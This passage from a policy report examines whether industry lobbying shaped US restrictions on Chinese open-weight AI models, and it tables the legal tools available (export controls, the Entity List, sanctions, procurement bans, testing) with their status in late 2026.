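MacCarthy offers the most direct evidence that lobbying worked, writing that the exclusion of open models from the August review "seems to have stemmed in part" from a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. This is one commentator's judgement, and the campaign included the startups' own letter and meetings in Washington. The framework appeared less than two weeks after the letter, which fits MacCarthy's account. But the June order had already made the review voluntary, and the AI Action Plan had supported open models a year earlier. A draft of the framework from before 24 July that included open models would be much stronger evidence, but no such draft is public.

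There is even less reason to credit the letter with the absence of new Entity List entries. The administration had already put off listing DeepSeek in June to protect relations with Beijing, and Trump was still talking about those relations in November. David Sacks suggested another reason in the autumn. Zhou reports that, after Anthropic introduced stronger defences against distillation, Sacks said such measures could make government action less urgent.

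Congress mostly moved toward restrictions. Within four months of the letter, members had proposed two procurement bans on Chinese models, and two House committees had warned American companies against using them. These measures all target Chinese models, though the Senate's definition of derivative models could also keep some American ones out of the Defense Department. The companies probably strengthened the position of officials who already opposed restrictions, but there is no public evidence that the companies changed a decision.

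### Where each tool stood in December 2026

| Tool | Legal authority | What it could stop | Once people have copied the weights | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Export Control Reform Act | Private transfers abroad, and perhaps publication if Commerce changed its rules | They cannot recall copies | Published weights remain largely exempt; Commerce lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June |
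| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | Supplies of American chips and technology to a developer | Americans can still download and use them | Zhipu is on the list; Commerce had added no developer over distillation by mid-October |
| Financial sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Payments to a developer and licence agreements with it | Free copies may fall under the exception for informational materials | Bessent threatened them in July; none had followed by mid-October |
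| Supply-chain rules | Executive Order 13873 | Commercial hosting, and products that contain Chinese models | Private and renamed copies are hard to find | Draft rules stalled in 2025 |
| Procurement bans | New legislation | Federal use, and sales to the government | They affect only government suppliers | Two proposals were before Congress in October |
| Disclosure | New legislation | Undeclared use by American companies | It works only if companies know what they are running | House committees called for better tracking in November |
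| Testing before release | New legislation, if mandatory | Publication of models that fail | It comes too late | The voluntary review apparently excludes open models; Senate negotiators had a draft in September |
| Limits on remote access to chips | Export Control Reform Act | Training of new Chinese models on American chips abroad | They do not affect existing models | In force since 16 November |
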